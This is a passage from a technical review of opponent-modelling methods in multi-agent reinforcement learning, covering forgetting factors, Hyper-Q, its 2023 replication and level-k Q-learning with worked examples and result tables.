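Action 1 earns about 30 more than the safe mix against the opponent in the payoff table, but it guarantees only 150, while the mix guarantees 292. The learner could also choose a strategy between the two.

| Probability of action 1 | Expected value if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 (safe mix) | 303 | 292 |
| 0.70 | 314 | 240 |
| 0.85 | 323 | 195 |
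| 1 (best response) | 332.5 | 150 |

Every 0.1 added to the probability of action 1 raises the expected value by 6.25 and lowers the guarantee by 30. The full best response is better if the opponent nearly always behaves as the model predicts. If the opponent departs from its usual habits to play Y on more than about 17% of visits, the safe mix earns more. Against an opponent that plays its equilibrium strategy, both actions earn 292, so the learner gains nothing by modelling it.

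Littman's soccer results showed the same trade, since the policy that did best against the hand-built player lost every completed game to its challenger.

Apart from exploration, opponent modelling Q-learning plays a single action in each state, so it always takes the extreme position in the bottom row. Uther and Veloso acknowledged that if it stopped updating, it would fail against a learning opponent in the same way as Q-learning. In the payoff table, it would then play action 1 every time, and the opponent would soon find Y.

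An opponent that knows the method can exploit the learner even while it is updating. The learner's model depends only on the opponent's past moves, so the opponent can calculate what the learner will do next. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the learner knows the payoffs and plays rock when its counts are tied. The opponent opens with paper and wins. Having seen only paper, the learner plays scissors, and the opponent plays rock. The learner has now seen paper and rock once each, so its best reply is paper, and the opponent plays scissors. The counts are tied again, so the opponent can repeat the sequence and win every round.

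The learner's model in this example is accurate about how often the opponent plays each move, which is a third of the time. Robinson's theorem does not apply, because only one of the players is using fictitious play. Breaking ties at random would prevent only one in three of the learner's losses, on average. If the learner also counted which move the opponent tends to play after each of its own previous moves, it would soon learn this sequence. But the opponent could still predict the learner's next move from its own record if the learner did not randomise.

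## How fast a separate opponent model adapts

Uther and Veloso thought opponent modelling worked because it detects a change in the opponent sooner than ordinary Q-learning does. They noted that the two methods look very similar. Ordinary Q-learning also learns about the opponent, through the same small updates that teach it the rest of the game. But if the opponent starts to defend differently, a Q-learner has to revise the value of every action the new defence affects, one update at a time. An opponent-modelling learner observes the change directly in the opponent's moves, so it can recalculate the value of the state and pass it back to earlier states faster than the learning rate would otherwise allow. Uther and Veloso called this more efficient assignment of credit and blame, since the learner can attribute its losses to the opponent's new behaviour.

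The strength of this argument about tracking speed depends on how quickly the opponent model changes, and the learner gives every past move equal weight.

### One switch in matching pennies

Suppose the learner wins 1 when its coin matches the opponent's and loses 1 when it doesn't. The opponent has shown heads in each of the first 10,000 rounds and now switches to tails for good. Each round is a separate game, so there is no next state to value.

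By this time an independent Q-learner values heads at 1 and tails at −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value for heads after n losses is −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ. This approaches −1 but never falls below it, so the learner prefers heads until it happens to try tails. With 5% random moves, half of them tails, that takes 40 rounds on average. One try raises the value of tails to −0.8, and the value of heads falls below −0.8 after 22 losses. The learner needs both the losses and the random try, which together take about 45 rounds on average and more than 90 in about one case in ten.

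A higher learning rate hardly helps. At a rate of 0.5 the learner needs only two losses, but it still has to wait for the random try. Exploring more would shorten the wait, but the learner would then lose more rounds to random moves while the opponent was still showing heads.

A learner with a joint-action table and an opponent model can already know the payoff for each pair of coins. It only has to learn that the opponent now shows tails, which it can observe whichever coin it shows itself. If its model moves 10% of the way towards each new observation, the estimated probability of heads is 0.53 after six tails and 0.48 after seven, so the learner switches after seven rounds without making any random moves.

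With lifetime counts, the estimate stays at or above one half until the opponent has shown tails more than 10,000 times.

| Learner | Rounds before it switches to tails |
|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, learning rate 0.1, 5% random moves | About 45 on average |
| Opponent model that moves 10% towards each observation | 7 |
| Opponent model with lifetime counts | 10,001 |

A model that counts every move equally can therefore adapt much more slowly than a learner with no model, because the n-th observation in a state moves a lifetime average only 1/n of the way. After ten visits to a state, each new observation moves the counted frequencies less than 10% of the way, while a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its value 10% of the way on every update. Uther and Veloso's explanation fits their algorithm best in states that the learner has rarely visited. In their game both players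 start from fixed positions, so the learner keeps returning to the opening, and its model becomes slowest there.

### Values for the move not taken

In the pennies example, the Q-learner and the 10% model lower their value for heads at the same pace. After the opponent has played n tails, the model's expected value for heads is 0.9ⁿ − (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which equals the Q-learner's −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ, and both fall below zero on the seventh round. The model also raises its value for tails to 1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, while the Q-learner leaves its value for tails at −1 until it tries tails. All of the model's advantage here comes from updating the value of a move that the learner did not make.

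Claus and Boutilier found a mild form of this effect in their meeting-place game. They attributed the small lead of their joint-action learners to a larger gap between the values of the two actions, which made the learners choose the better action slightly more often.

The advantage disappears if the other action's value does not depend on the opponent. At the doorway, where waiting always earns 2, a model with a 10% step starts waiting no sooner than a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 when the other robot yields less often. But when the other robot goes back to yielding as often as before, the model detects the change in about four encounters, while the Q-learner takes about 160.

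A gap in the joint-action table can slow the model-based learner down. If the opponent has shown heads 10,000 times and never tails, the learner has had no chance to learn its payoffs against tails. Suppose both of those entries start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. When the opponent switches to tails, the learner shows heads 13 times before tails looks better, unless a random move helps it sooner. It needs only seven rounds when it knows the payoffs.

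Distance from the doorway also slows adaptation. When the learner is one step short of the doorway, the step is worth 6.3 and the detour 5. After the other robot changes its behaviour, the doorway is worth 2 and the step only 1.8, so the learner should take the detour. But the table stores the value of the step, and that value moves only a tenth of the way towards its new target on each trip.

| How the learner follows the other robot's change | Trips before it takes the detour |
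|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, learning rate 0.1 | 9 |
| Opponent model with a 10% step | 9 |
| Opponent model with a 30% step | 6 |
| Opponent model that registers the change at once | 4 |

These are average-case figures. They support Uther and Veloso's argument that a change in the model can reach earlier states faster than the normal learning rate would allow, but only if the model adapts faster than the Q-table does. Even with a perfect model, the values at every earlier state lag because they still change at the learning rate.

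### Forgetting old moves

The simplest remedy for stale counts is recency weighting, which gives recent moves more weight than old ones. With a step size m between 0 and 1, the learner updates its model after each visit to state s:

p(o|s) ← (1 − m) p(o|s) + m, for the move o that the opponent made

p(o|s) ← (1 − m) p(o|s), for every other move

A move that the learner saw k visits ago has weight m(1 − m)ᵏ. An observation loses half its weight after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − m) visits, which is the model's half-life.

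Gallego and colleagues get the same effect with counts. After each move, their learner multiplies all the counts by a forget factor f, between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the count for the move it has just seen. Over time the total approaches 1/(1 − f), so the model reflects roughly the last 1/(1 − f) moves. Once the total has settled, f corresponds to a step size of 1 − f. With their forget factor of 0.8, the total settles at 5. If the counts are then 5 for heads and 0 for tails, four tails in a row bring them to about 2 for heads and 3 for tails.

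In a game with many states, the learner should discount a state's counts only when it visits that state. Littman's soccer grid has 760 states, so each comes up about once in 760 steps if play spreads evenly. Multiplying all the counts by 0.99 at every step would leave about 0.05% of a state's counts by its next visit.

Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier because the learner relies on fewer moves. The table's last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate when the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time and never changes.

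| Step size m | Forget factor f | Approximate number of moves in the model | Half-life | Rounds to respond in the pennies example | Noise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.1 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 14 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 69 | 0.03 |

The noise lowers the learner's reward. Against the opponent that shows heads 60% of the time, a learner that always shows heads wins 0.2 a round on average. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls below one half in about 19% of rounds. In those rounds the learner shows tails and loses 0.2 on average, which reduces its overall average to about 0.12. With a step size of 0.01 it earns nearly the full 0.2, but if the opponent switches to showing tails 60% of the time, the learner takes about ten times as long to adapt. The larger step size earns more only if the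 opponent switches at least once every few hundred rounds. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* uses the example of grocery prices to explain that an estimate with a constant step size can track a changing quantity but never converges on a fixed average.

No single step size suits both a slow drift and a sudden jump in the opponent's behaviour, so *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (Smyrnakis and Leslie, 2011) adjusts the forgetting factor during play. After each move, the learner checks whether a slightly higher factor would have made its model assign more probability to the move the opponent just made. If so, it raises the factor a little, and if not, it lowers it. A sudden change in behaviour produces a run of moves to which the model gave low probability, so the factor drops and old moves lose weight faster.

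They tried this on two artificial opponents with two actions over 1,000 rounds. One drifted smoothly between its actions. The other played only the first action for 250 rounds, only the second for 500, and then the first again. The results depended on the starting value of the factor:

- At 0.55, the model of the drifting opponent reacted to random variation in its moves as if its strategy had changed.
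- At 0.8 or 0.9, the model followed both jumps.
- At 0.95, the model followed the first jump, but the factor then rose to 1. From that point the model counted all moves equally and missed the second jump.
- At 0.99, the model missed the first jump but caught the second, because by then the first action had become so unlikely that its return pushed the factor down.

Smyrnakis and Leslie chose a starting factor of 0.8. They acknowledged that a fixed factor of 0.95 would also have followed the drifting opponent well, but in a real application nobody would know that in advance. Their method replaces one setting that is hard to choose with two that are somewhat easier, the starting factor and the rate at which it adjusts.

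They also measured rewards in a three-player version of the climbing game, where the best outcome gives every player 100 and some near misses carry a penalty of 300. The players knew the payoffs, all used the same method and chose their actions with some randomness. Over 1,000 rounds, players with equal-weight counts averaged 70.3, those with a fixed step size of 0.1 averaged 91.7, and those with the adaptive factor averaged 95.3. In runs of 200 rounds, the adaptive players averaged 90.1 and the fixed-step players 63.1. This is good evidence for forgetting old observations when everyone is learning at once. A partner's early moves are a poor guide to what it will do later, and equal-weight counts give early moves as much weight as recent ones.

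The adaptive version did not always beat the fixed step. In a simulation where ambulances had to divide themselves among three accidents, ten fixed-step ambulances rescued everyone in 95.5% of trials and ten adaptive ones in 82%. With 20 ambulances, the figures were about 61% for the fixed step and 81% for the adaptive version.

Gallego and colleagues tested forgetting against an opponent that responds to the learner. The learner repeatedly chooses between two boxes, one worth 50 and the other −50. The opponent keeps its own recency-weighted estimate of the learner's choices and puts the prize in the box it thinks the learner is less likely to choose. Over 5,000 rounds, an independent Q-learner ended up earning about −20 a round, while a learner with an opponent model and a forget factor of 0.8 earned about 0. A player choosing at random would also average 0, so the model kept the learner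 from being exploited but did not let it exploit the opponent. Gallego and colleagues did not test the same learner without forgetting, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from forgetting and how much from having a model.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes other methods that detect when the opponent switches strategy and respond to the switch, instead of forgetting at a steady rate.

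### The Hexcer tests

Uther and Veloso's measurements come from Hexcer, their hexagonal version of grid soccer. The two players move at the same time, one cell in any of six directions. When both try to enter the same cell, one is chosen at random to move there, and if either had the ball, the player that moves gets it. A player wins by getting the ball into the correct goal and loses by carrying it into the wrong one. The board is larger than Littman's, and with six moves each, the players have 36 joint actions in every state.

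The table shows the share of games that the first-named method won in each pairing, averaged over the 20 repeats. Standard deviations are in brackets, in percentage points.

| Pairing | First 50,000 games | Last 50,000 games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning against minimax-Q | 73% (7) | 55% (6) | 64% (5) |
| Opponent modelling against Q-learning | 60% (23) | 59% (12) | 60% (12) |
| Opponent modelling against minimax-Q | 68% (10) | 57% (9) | 62% (6) |
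| Prioritised sweeping against Q-learning | 89% (2) | 88% (1) | 89% (1) |
| Prioritised sweeping against minimax-Q | 94% (1) | 88% (1) | 91% (1) |
| Prioritised sweeping against opponent modelling | 87% (4) | 84% (2) | 86% (2) |

All of these leads are statistically significant at the 1% level except that of opponent modelling over Q-learning in the first 50,000 games.

That exception matters because Uther and Veloso wrote that Q-learning "learns a little faster" than opponent modelling, and their own table does not support this. Opponent modelling won 60% of the early games on average, which is weak evidence that it learned faster. The results varied so much between repeats that the average has a standard error of about 5 points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above an even split. Q-learning probably did take the early lead in some repeats.

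Uther and Veloso may have been comparing how the two methods did against minimax-Q. Q-learning won 73% of the first 50,000 games and opponent modelling won 68%, while in the last 50,000 Q-learning won 55% and opponent modelling won 57%. This fits their description of Q-learning as learning a little faster but not learning to play as well. However, the early 5-point gap is only about two standard errors. The description may also be a mistake, since they never finished correcting the paper. Either way, the head-to-head result is the more direct comparison, and it gives no reason to think that the opponent model slowed learning down.

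This also casts doubt on their explanation that minimax-Q started slowly because its table is larger. The opponent-modelling learner needs a table just as large, and it did not fall behind Q-learning. A more likely cause is that minimax-Q values states pessimistically.

The tests do not isolate tracking speed, so they cannot confirm Uther and Veloso's explanation of why opponent modelling works. The results would look much the same if the model had helped for another reason, such as making the value estimates less noisy. Uther and Veloso did not test a version that forgets old moves, which would have been the most direct check.

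### Learning the whole game from counts

Prioritised sweeping, which Moore and Atkeson introduced in 1993, beat all the other methods by a wide margin. The learner counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and calculates Q-values from these counts using the equations for an MDP. When the value of a state changes, the learner queues the actions that lead to that state, with the largest changes first, and works through the queue as play continues.

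Uther and Veloso thought the other methods lost because they wasted most of their early experience. All Q-values start at zero, so no update has any effect until the first goal, and that goal changes only one entry. A Q-learner needs roughly five wins along the same path before a state five moves from the goal has a value above zero. Prioritised sweeping stores the path and can pass the value back along it during later play. They limited it to two updates per move, one for the latest experience and one from the queue. That was still twice as many updates as Q-learning made, but the difference seems unlikely to account for a lead of this size.

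Uther and Veloso treated prioritised sweeping as a form of opponent modelling, because the opponent's behaviour affects how often each action leads to each next state. The learner does not need to see which move the opponent made, but its counts adapt slowly, as lifetime counts of moves do. In the pennies example, after 10,000 rounds of heads, a learner that calculates its values from all its past results would need about another 10,000 rounds to switch to tails. Keeping all past results helps a learner that starts from nothing but delays a trained one when the opponent changes, and in Hexcer the benefit is much larger than the harm.

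They also let the prioritised-sweeping learner learn from the opponent's moves by flipping the board and treating those moves as its own. On the flipped board the learner takes the opponent's place, so its opponent model could count the learner's own moves as the opponent's habits. To avoid this, they used the flipped data to show the learner which transitions were possible but left it out of the counts. The learner with this extra data won 54% of the first 50,000 games against an otherwise identical learner and about half of the rest. They concluded that the method is useful when the opponent knows more than the learner.

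A larger gain came from sharing experience between similar states. A table stores separate values for two positions even if they differ only in that an opponent too far behind to matter is one cell away from where it was. In Fitted Prioritised Sweeping, the learner chooses its actions from a smoothed version of the table, which it rebuilds after each game. This learner won 79% of its games against standard prioritised sweeping, though Uther and Veloso ran only 1,000 games because the updates were slow.

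An opponent model that keeps separate frequencies for each state is also slow to follow a change in the opponent, because it has to learn the same change again in every state. If an opponent on Littman's soccer grid changed its habits in all 760 states at once, a model with a 10% step that needed seven visits to each state would take at least 5,320 moves to catch up.

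## Hyper-Q and the opponent's strategy as part of the state

A learner with a separate opponent model has to revise its values for earlier states whenever the opponent changes its habits, even if the opponent is returning to old ones. In 2003 Gerald Tesauro of IBM proposed Hyper-Q, which stores a separate value for each strategy the opponent might be using. If the learner has met a strategy before, it then only has to recognise it.

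For example, when the robot is one step short of the doorway, stepping forward is worth 6.3 if the other robot yields 80% of the time and 1.8 if it yields 30% of the time. A Hyper-Q learner can store both values, so it switches to the detour, worth 5, as soon as its estimate of how often the other robot yields drops from 80% to 30%.

### Values for whole strategies

The table that Tesauro describes in *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* holds Q(s,y,x), where y is the opponent's estimated mixed strategy and x is the learner's own. The learner draws an action from x, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and revises its estimate of the opponent's strategy to y′. It then updates:

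Q(s,y,x) ← (1 − α) Q(s,y,x) + α [ r + γ max_x′ Q(s′,y′,x′) ]

The greedy rule picks the strategy with the highest stored value for the current state and estimate:

x̂(s,y) = argmax_x Q(s,y,x)

Unlike methods with a joint-action table, Hyper-Q can value the next state with the ordinary maximum, because y′ already describes how the opponent is likely to move.

The update also gives the learner credit for changing the opponent's strategy. Suppose the two robots meet repeatedly at the doorway, with a discount factor of 0.9 between encounters, and the other robot always makes its best reply to the learner's previous move. So far the learner has waited and the other robot has gone. A learner that only counts the other robot's moves will keep waiting, since going would cause a collision, and the other robot will keep going. If the learner goes, it loses 5 now, but the other robot yields from then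 on, and 10 per encounter is worth 100 in total after discounting. Going is worth −5 + 0.9 × 100 = 85, while waiting once more and going next time is worth 2 + 0.9 × 85 = 78.5. A Hyper-Q learner that has learned these values therefore goes, despite the collision.

### Opponents that make the problem stationary

Tesauro did not expect Hyper-Q to converge against every opponent. He identified three kinds for which the pair (s,y) behaves like the state of an ordinary MDP, provided that the learner knows y:

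- The opponent's strategy is fixed.
- The strategy changes by a fixed rule of its own, y′ = f(s,y), whatever the learner does. This is a reasonable approximation when there are so many players that one learner hardly affects the rest.
- The opponent knows the learner's strategy and reacts to it by a fixed rule, y′ = f(s,y,x).

In all three cases, a given state, opponent strategy and learner strategy always lead to the same distribution of rewards and next strategies, so old experience stays valid while the opponent changes. The doorway example belongs to the third case.

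The argument holds only if the learner knows y. If it has to infer y from moves, then an opponent whose chance of playing rock is rising through 50% can look the same as one whose chance is falling through 50%, although the two will behave differently next. The learner then faces a partially observable MDP, in which it cannot see the whole state, so the convergence proof for Q-learning does not apply.

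Hidden memory causes the same problem even when the learner knows y exactly. A policy hill-climber adjusts its strategy using its own Q-table, which the learner cannot see. Two hill-climbers may play the same mixture today while one is moving towards rock and the other towards paper, and Hyper-Q uses the same entry for both.

Mixed strategies are also continuous, so a table can only hold a grid of them. Tesauro used a grid with steps of 1/24. An opponent whose strategy changes in smaller steps can stay at one grid point for many rounds and then jump to the next. The chance of a jump depends on how long it has been there, which the table does not record. Tesauro thought that a more careful grid method would provably converge for the three kinds of opponent, but he did not attempt a proof for his own method.

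The learner must also encounter each opponent strategy often enough to learn about it, and it can't choose which ones it encounters. Tesauro argued that gaps in the table should have almost no effect on performance, because the learner rarely needs entries for strategies it rarely encounters. That is reasonable for average reward, but less reassuring if the opponent suddenly adopts a new strategy after training, because the learner will have no useful values stored for it.

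### Estimating the strategy

Tesauro rejected explicit models of how the opponent learns because the range of possible models is very large and because they risk an infinite regress, in which A's model of B has to include B's model of A. He instead used two simpler estimators, both with a step size μ of 0.005.

One is the moving average already described under recency weighting. The other applies Bayes' rule to the strategies on the grid. It starts by treating them all as equally likely, and after each move it recalculates the probability of each strategy y given the recent history H:

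P(y|H) ∝ Π_k y(a_k)^(w_k), with w_k = 1 − μ(t − k)

Here y(a_k) is the probability that strategy y gives to the move the opponent made in round k, and t is the current round. The weights fall linearly from 1 for the latest move to 0 for a move 200 rounds old.

With the same μ, the two estimators have quite different memories. The Bayesian method's most probable strategy is the weighted frequency of recent moves, rounded to the grid, so its lag can be calculated directly.

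| | Moving average | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the moves it uses | 199 rounds | 66 rounds |
| Rounds to respond in the pennies example | 139 | 59 |
| Weight still on old moves 200 rounds after a switch | 37% | 0% |
| Noise (standard deviation) for a move played a third of the time | 0.024 | 0.038 |

Both are slower than the seven rounds needed with a step size of 0.1, although a step size that large would blur the estimate across several grid points. Tesauro plotted both estimates for a gradient-following rock-paper-scissors player. The Bayesian estimate generally tracked the true probability better but was noisier, as expected from the table, with large errors whenever the players restarted. At least part of its advantage therefore comes from a shorter memory, which a moving average with a larger step size would also have.

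The Bayesian learner updates the entries for all opponent strategies y at once, each in proportion to its probability P(y|H), and picks the x with the highest average value under that distribution.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Tesauro's tests used one game, rock-paper-scissors, which has a single state. The grid gives each player 325 mixed strategies, so the table has 325², or 105,625, entries. He ran the learner for about 1.6 million rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01. If the rounds were spread evenly, each entry would get about 15 updates, enough to move its value only 14% of the way towards its target. Both players restarted from random strategies every 1,000 rounds. He compared the two estimators with an "omniscient" learner that knew the opponent's exact strategy.

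The first opponent used infinitesimal gradient ascent (IGA). It observes the learner's mixed strategy and, by a fixed rule, shifts its own slightly in the direction that would raise its immediate payoff. Hyper-Q earned a small positive average, under 0.04 a round on the plot. The Bayesian learner started by far the worst but ended clearly ahead of the moving-average learner and close to the omniscient one.

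Some of the profit came from exploiting the opponent while it was still moving away from a random starting point. Tesauro ran a longer game without further restarts, in which this phase lasted a few thousand rounds at most. Afterward, the Hyper-Q learner kept IGA moving erratically between two probabilities for rock and two for paper, so IGA never reached the equilibrium, and the learner continued to profit. The main test restarted every 1,000 rounds, so it must have consisted largely of the early phase.

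The other opponent was a policy hill-climber (PHC), which falls outside the three kinds because its Q-table is hidden. Hyper-Q still did better against it than against IGA. *Efficient Bayesian Ultra-Q Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (Gauderis, Denoodt and colleagues, 2023) gives the final reward, read from Tesauro's plot, as about 0.1 a round for the omniscient and moving-average learners and about 0.17 for the Bayesian learner.

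Tesauro could not explain why an estimate of the opponent's strategy worked better than perfect knowledge of it. One possibility is that a hill-climber's last 200 moves contain some information about its Q-values that its current strategy does not. Those Q-values reflect its recent rewards and affect its next strategy. Another possibility is that the Bayesian learner learned faster because it updated many entries per round.

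Tesauro also ran Hyper-Q against itself. Average rewards were close to zero, as expected. The Bellman error, which is the gap between a stored value and its update target, fell at least as low as it had against the other opponents. The players did not settle on the equilibrium of playing each action with probability one third, although the grid includes that point. They appeared to cycle among a few grid points, and Tesauro speculated that this might be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The low Bellman error means that each player could predict its own rewards, but it does not show how well either would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

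None of these tests measures how quickly the learner tracks its opponent. The restarts are sudden changes of strategy at known times, but Tesauro reported only averages, so the results do not show how many rounds the learner took to recover.

### The replication

Gauderis and colleagues rebuilt Hyper-Q twenty years later and could not reproduce the wins. The table gives average rewards per round.

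| Learner | Against PHC, Tesauro | Against PHC, Gauderis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | about 0.1 | worst of the Hyper-Q learners |
| Moving average | about 0.1 | about −0.15 |
| Bayesian | about 0.17 | about −0.10 |

A player that ignores its opponent and chooses each action with equal probability earns 0, so in the replication Hyper-Q did worse than a player that doesn't learn. Against IGA, every version finished between −0.01 and 0.01, because the IGA player reached the equilibrium and could not be exploited.

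Gauderis and colleagues think their opponents' step sizes probably differed from Tesauro's, which he did not publish. They also replaced his fixed restarts with random ones that came once per 1,000 rounds on average. Tesauro's formula for the Bayesian update uses a single next strategy y′, but the estimator supplies a distribution, so they used the highest expected value over that distribution. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so the replication does not refute Tesauro's findings, but it suggests that Hyper-Q's advantage depends heavily on such details.

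The puzzle about perfect knowledge also remains unsettled. The paper's results section ranks the omniscient learner last against PHC, but its discussion says that learner performed best. The paper attributes the poor result to PHC changing its strategy drastically at every step, which makes its current strategy useless as a guide. That is hard to reconcile with the reported step size of 0.01, at which PHC needs about 100 steps to go from never playing a move to always playing it.

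### How the table grows

With probabilities in steps of 1/24, the number of grid strategies for A actions is the number of ways to divide 24 units of probability among those actions. The table has the square of that number of entries for each state.

| Actions per player | Grid strategies per player | Hyper-Q entries per state | Joint-action entries per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 625 | 4 |
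| 3 | 325 | 105,625 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,925 | 8.6 million | 16 |
| 5 | 20,475 | 419 million | 25 |

For Littman's soccer grid, with 760 states and five actions, Hyper-Q would need a table of about 319 billion entries, compared with 19,000 for minimax-Q. Dividing probabilities into coarser steps of one quarter would reduce this to 3.7 million, but the table could not then represent a strategy that plays three actions with probability one third each. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a second opponent would increase the table from 105,625 entries to 34 million.

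These figures are for a y that describes the opponent's strategy only in the current state. But one step short of the doorway, the learner needs to know how the other robot behaves at the doorway itself. If y covers the opponent's strategy in all S states and there are G grid strategies, the table has S × G^(S+1) entries, which is 69 million with only two states and three actions. Tesauro acknowledged that the grid scales badly and hoped that other ways of approximating the values would make the method practical.

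*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) gives a similar result for R-FOS, a related tabular learner whose states can be the players' whole policies in an inner game, rounded to a grid. The amount of experience required for its theoretical guarantee grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the inner game, and so did the amount it needed in experiments on matching pennies.

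### Cheaper versions

Gauderis and colleagues designed Bayesian Ultra-Q to get more out of each reward. Similar strategies probably have similar values, so their learner updates the entire table after every round. It weights each entry by P(y|H) and by the cosine similarity between x and the strategy it actually used, x_used:

Q(y,x) ← Q(y,x) + α cos(x, x_used) P(y|H) [ r + γ max_x′ Σ_y′ P(y′|H′) Q(y′,x′) − Q(y,x) ]

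The sharing is broad. The cosine similarity between always playing rock and choosing evenly among the three moves is 0.58, so a reward earned by playing rock moves the value of the even mix more than half as far as it moves the value of rock. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the values no longer solve the original equations.

In rock-paper-scissors this brought no benefit. Ultra-Q matched the other versions against IGA and lost about 0.20 a round to PHC. It did much better in a noisy variant of the climbing game, where the best pair of moves earns 1 on average, narrowly missing that pair can lose 40, and the safest pair earns −5. Each kind of learner played a copy of itself in 20 runs of 600,000 rounds.

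Omniscient learners settled on the safe pair, as independent Q-learners tend to, so knowing a partner's strategy exactly did not help them coordinate. Learners with the moving average or the Bayesian estimate earned about −12, little better than the −13.2 of random play, and their strategies had barely changed. Gauderis and colleagues blame the lag of the moving average and the size of the table, which got fewer than six updates per entry. The Ultra-Q pair also started with the safe moves. After about 300,000 rounds they happened to try the best pair together, and the large reward spread across the table and led them to favour it. This is good evidence that sharing experience speeds up learning when the table is so large, though the gain depended on chance.

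Neural networks offer another way to share experience, but they make the opponent's strategy harder to describe, since a network's policy may depend on many thousands of weights. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) applied Tesauro's idea to teams that learn from stored experience. They reasoned that a learner needs to recognise only the policies its partners had when they generated the stored data, so they replaced y with two numbers, the training iteration and the exploration rate. This greatly improved networks without memory in small StarCraft battles. The two numbers work because all the partners train on the same schedule, and they carry no information about an unfamiliar opponent.

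Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, kept more of Hyper-Q's purpose. Their learner, LILI, compresses its record of the last interaction into a short vector z that represents the other agent's next strategy. It learns to do this by predicting the next interaction's states and rewards from z, so it never needs access to the other agent's policy. Its Q-function and policy both take z as an input.

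LILI maximises reward over many interactions, so it can learn to steer the other agent. In an air hockey game between two robot arms, the opponent aimed away from wherever the learner had last blocked, and the learner learned to block in places that drew the next shot to where it defended best. LILI outperformed the alternatives in this game and in four simulated tasks. Xie and colleagues assume that the other agent keeps the same strategy during each interaction and changes it predictably between interactions, but they concede that this may not be true when the other agent is also a reinforcement learner.

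## Modelling the opponent as a Q-learner

A Q-learning opponent picks its moves from a table of values that other players cannot see. Hyper-Q ignores that table, so it treats two opponents with the same current strategy alike even if one of them is about to change. In level-k Q-learning, the method of Gallego and colleagues, the learner estimates the table and uses it to predict the opponent's next move.

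"Level-k", a term from experimental economics, describes how many steps deep players reason about each other. A level-0 player ignores the others, as an independent Q-learner does. A level-1 player treats its opponent as level 0 and counts its moves, as Uther and Veloso's opponent-modelling learner did. A level-2 player treats its opponent as level 1, and so on. Tesauro avoided such models because they lead to an infinite regress, but Gallego and colleagues stop at a chosen level.

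### The level-2 update

A level-2 learner stores its own joint-action values Q(s,a,o) and an estimate Q̂(s,o,a) of the opponent's values. It also counts its own moves, because a level-1 opponent would count them.

1. Observe both moves, the learner's reward r, the opponent's reward r_o and the next state s′.
2. Update the opponent's table as a level-1 opponent would, with p(a′|s′) as the frequency of the learner's own past moves: Q̂(s,o,a) ← (1 − α₁) Q̂(s,o,a) + α₁ [ r_o + γ max_o′ Σ_a′ p(a′|s′) Q̂(s′,o′,a′) ].
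3. Predict that in s′ the opponent will make the move with the highest expected value in that table, apart from a small chance of a random move. This gives the opponent model p(o′|s′).
4. Update the learner's own table: Q(s,a,o) ← (1 − α₂) Q(s,a,o) + α₂ [ r + γ max_a′ Σ_o′ p(o′|s′) Q(s′,a′,o′) ].

The last step is the same update that a counting learner makes. Only the source of the opponent model differs.

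In the two-box game described earlier, the opponent puts a prize of 50 in the box it thinks the learner is less likely to choose, and the learner loses 50 if it chooses the other box. Suppose the learner has chosen box 1 60% of the time and assumes that the opponent gains whatever the learner loses. For the opponent, putting the prize in box 1 is then worth 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 50 = −10, and putting it in box 2 is worth 10. The learner therefore predicts box 2 and chooses it. Once it has chosen box 2 more often than box 1, it predicts box 1 instead. A learner that counts the opponent's moves detects the opponent's switch only after it has happened.

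But a level-2 learner's prediction depends only on the opponent's rewards and the learner's own moves. If the opponent changes its behaviour for some other reason, the level-2 learner keeps predicting the old behaviour, while a counting learner would eventually adjust its predictions.

The learner also has to see the opponent's rewards, as in Nash-Q. Gallego and colleagues argue that this is realistic in security, where defenders can usually learn an attacker's actions and the resulting damage from logs and forensic reports. In the two-box game, they did not give the learner the opponent's rewards and used the negative of its own rewards instead. Rescaling these to 1 and −1, or to 1 and 0, gave similar results.

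Memory and running time grow linearly with the level k, since each level adds one table and one update. In the two-box tests, independent Q-learning took 10.9 seconds, level 1 took 18.6, level 2 took 25.7 and level 3 took 34.5. On Littman's soccer grid, a level-2 learner would need two tables the size of minimax-Q's, which is far less memory than Hyper-Q would need.

### Results against an adaptive adversary

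In the two-box game, the independent Q-learner lost about 20 a round, the level-1 learner with forgetting broke even, and the level-2 learner earned about 40. To average 40, the level-2 learner must have found the prize in about 90% of rounds, compared with 50% for the level-1 learner. If it kept exploring at the initial rate of 10%, it would earn only 45 even with perfect prediction, because half of its random moves would go to the wrong box. So it followed nearly all of the opponent's switches. This is good evidence that it tracks the opponent quickly, but only when the opponent switches in response to the learner's own moves.

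The adversary only tracked the learner's recent choices, so it was not a Q-learner. Gallego and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method tolerates a wrong model of the opponent. The error was mild, though, since a level-1 Q-learner with opposite rewards would also have put the prize in the box the learner chose less often.

They also tried a version in which the learner has to walk through a room to reach a box and loses 1 for every step. The independent learner did even worse there, while the level-2 learner still earned a positive reward overall. Learning rates from 0.005 to 1 made little difference to the level-2 learner, but the starting exploration rate did. It averaged between 46 and 49 when exploration started at 1%, and only 15 or 16 when it started at 50%.

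Two other tests went beyond a single opponent and a small table:

- The learner spread two resources over three sites while two attackers each struck the site they thought it least likely to defend. A level-1 learner did better than an independent one.
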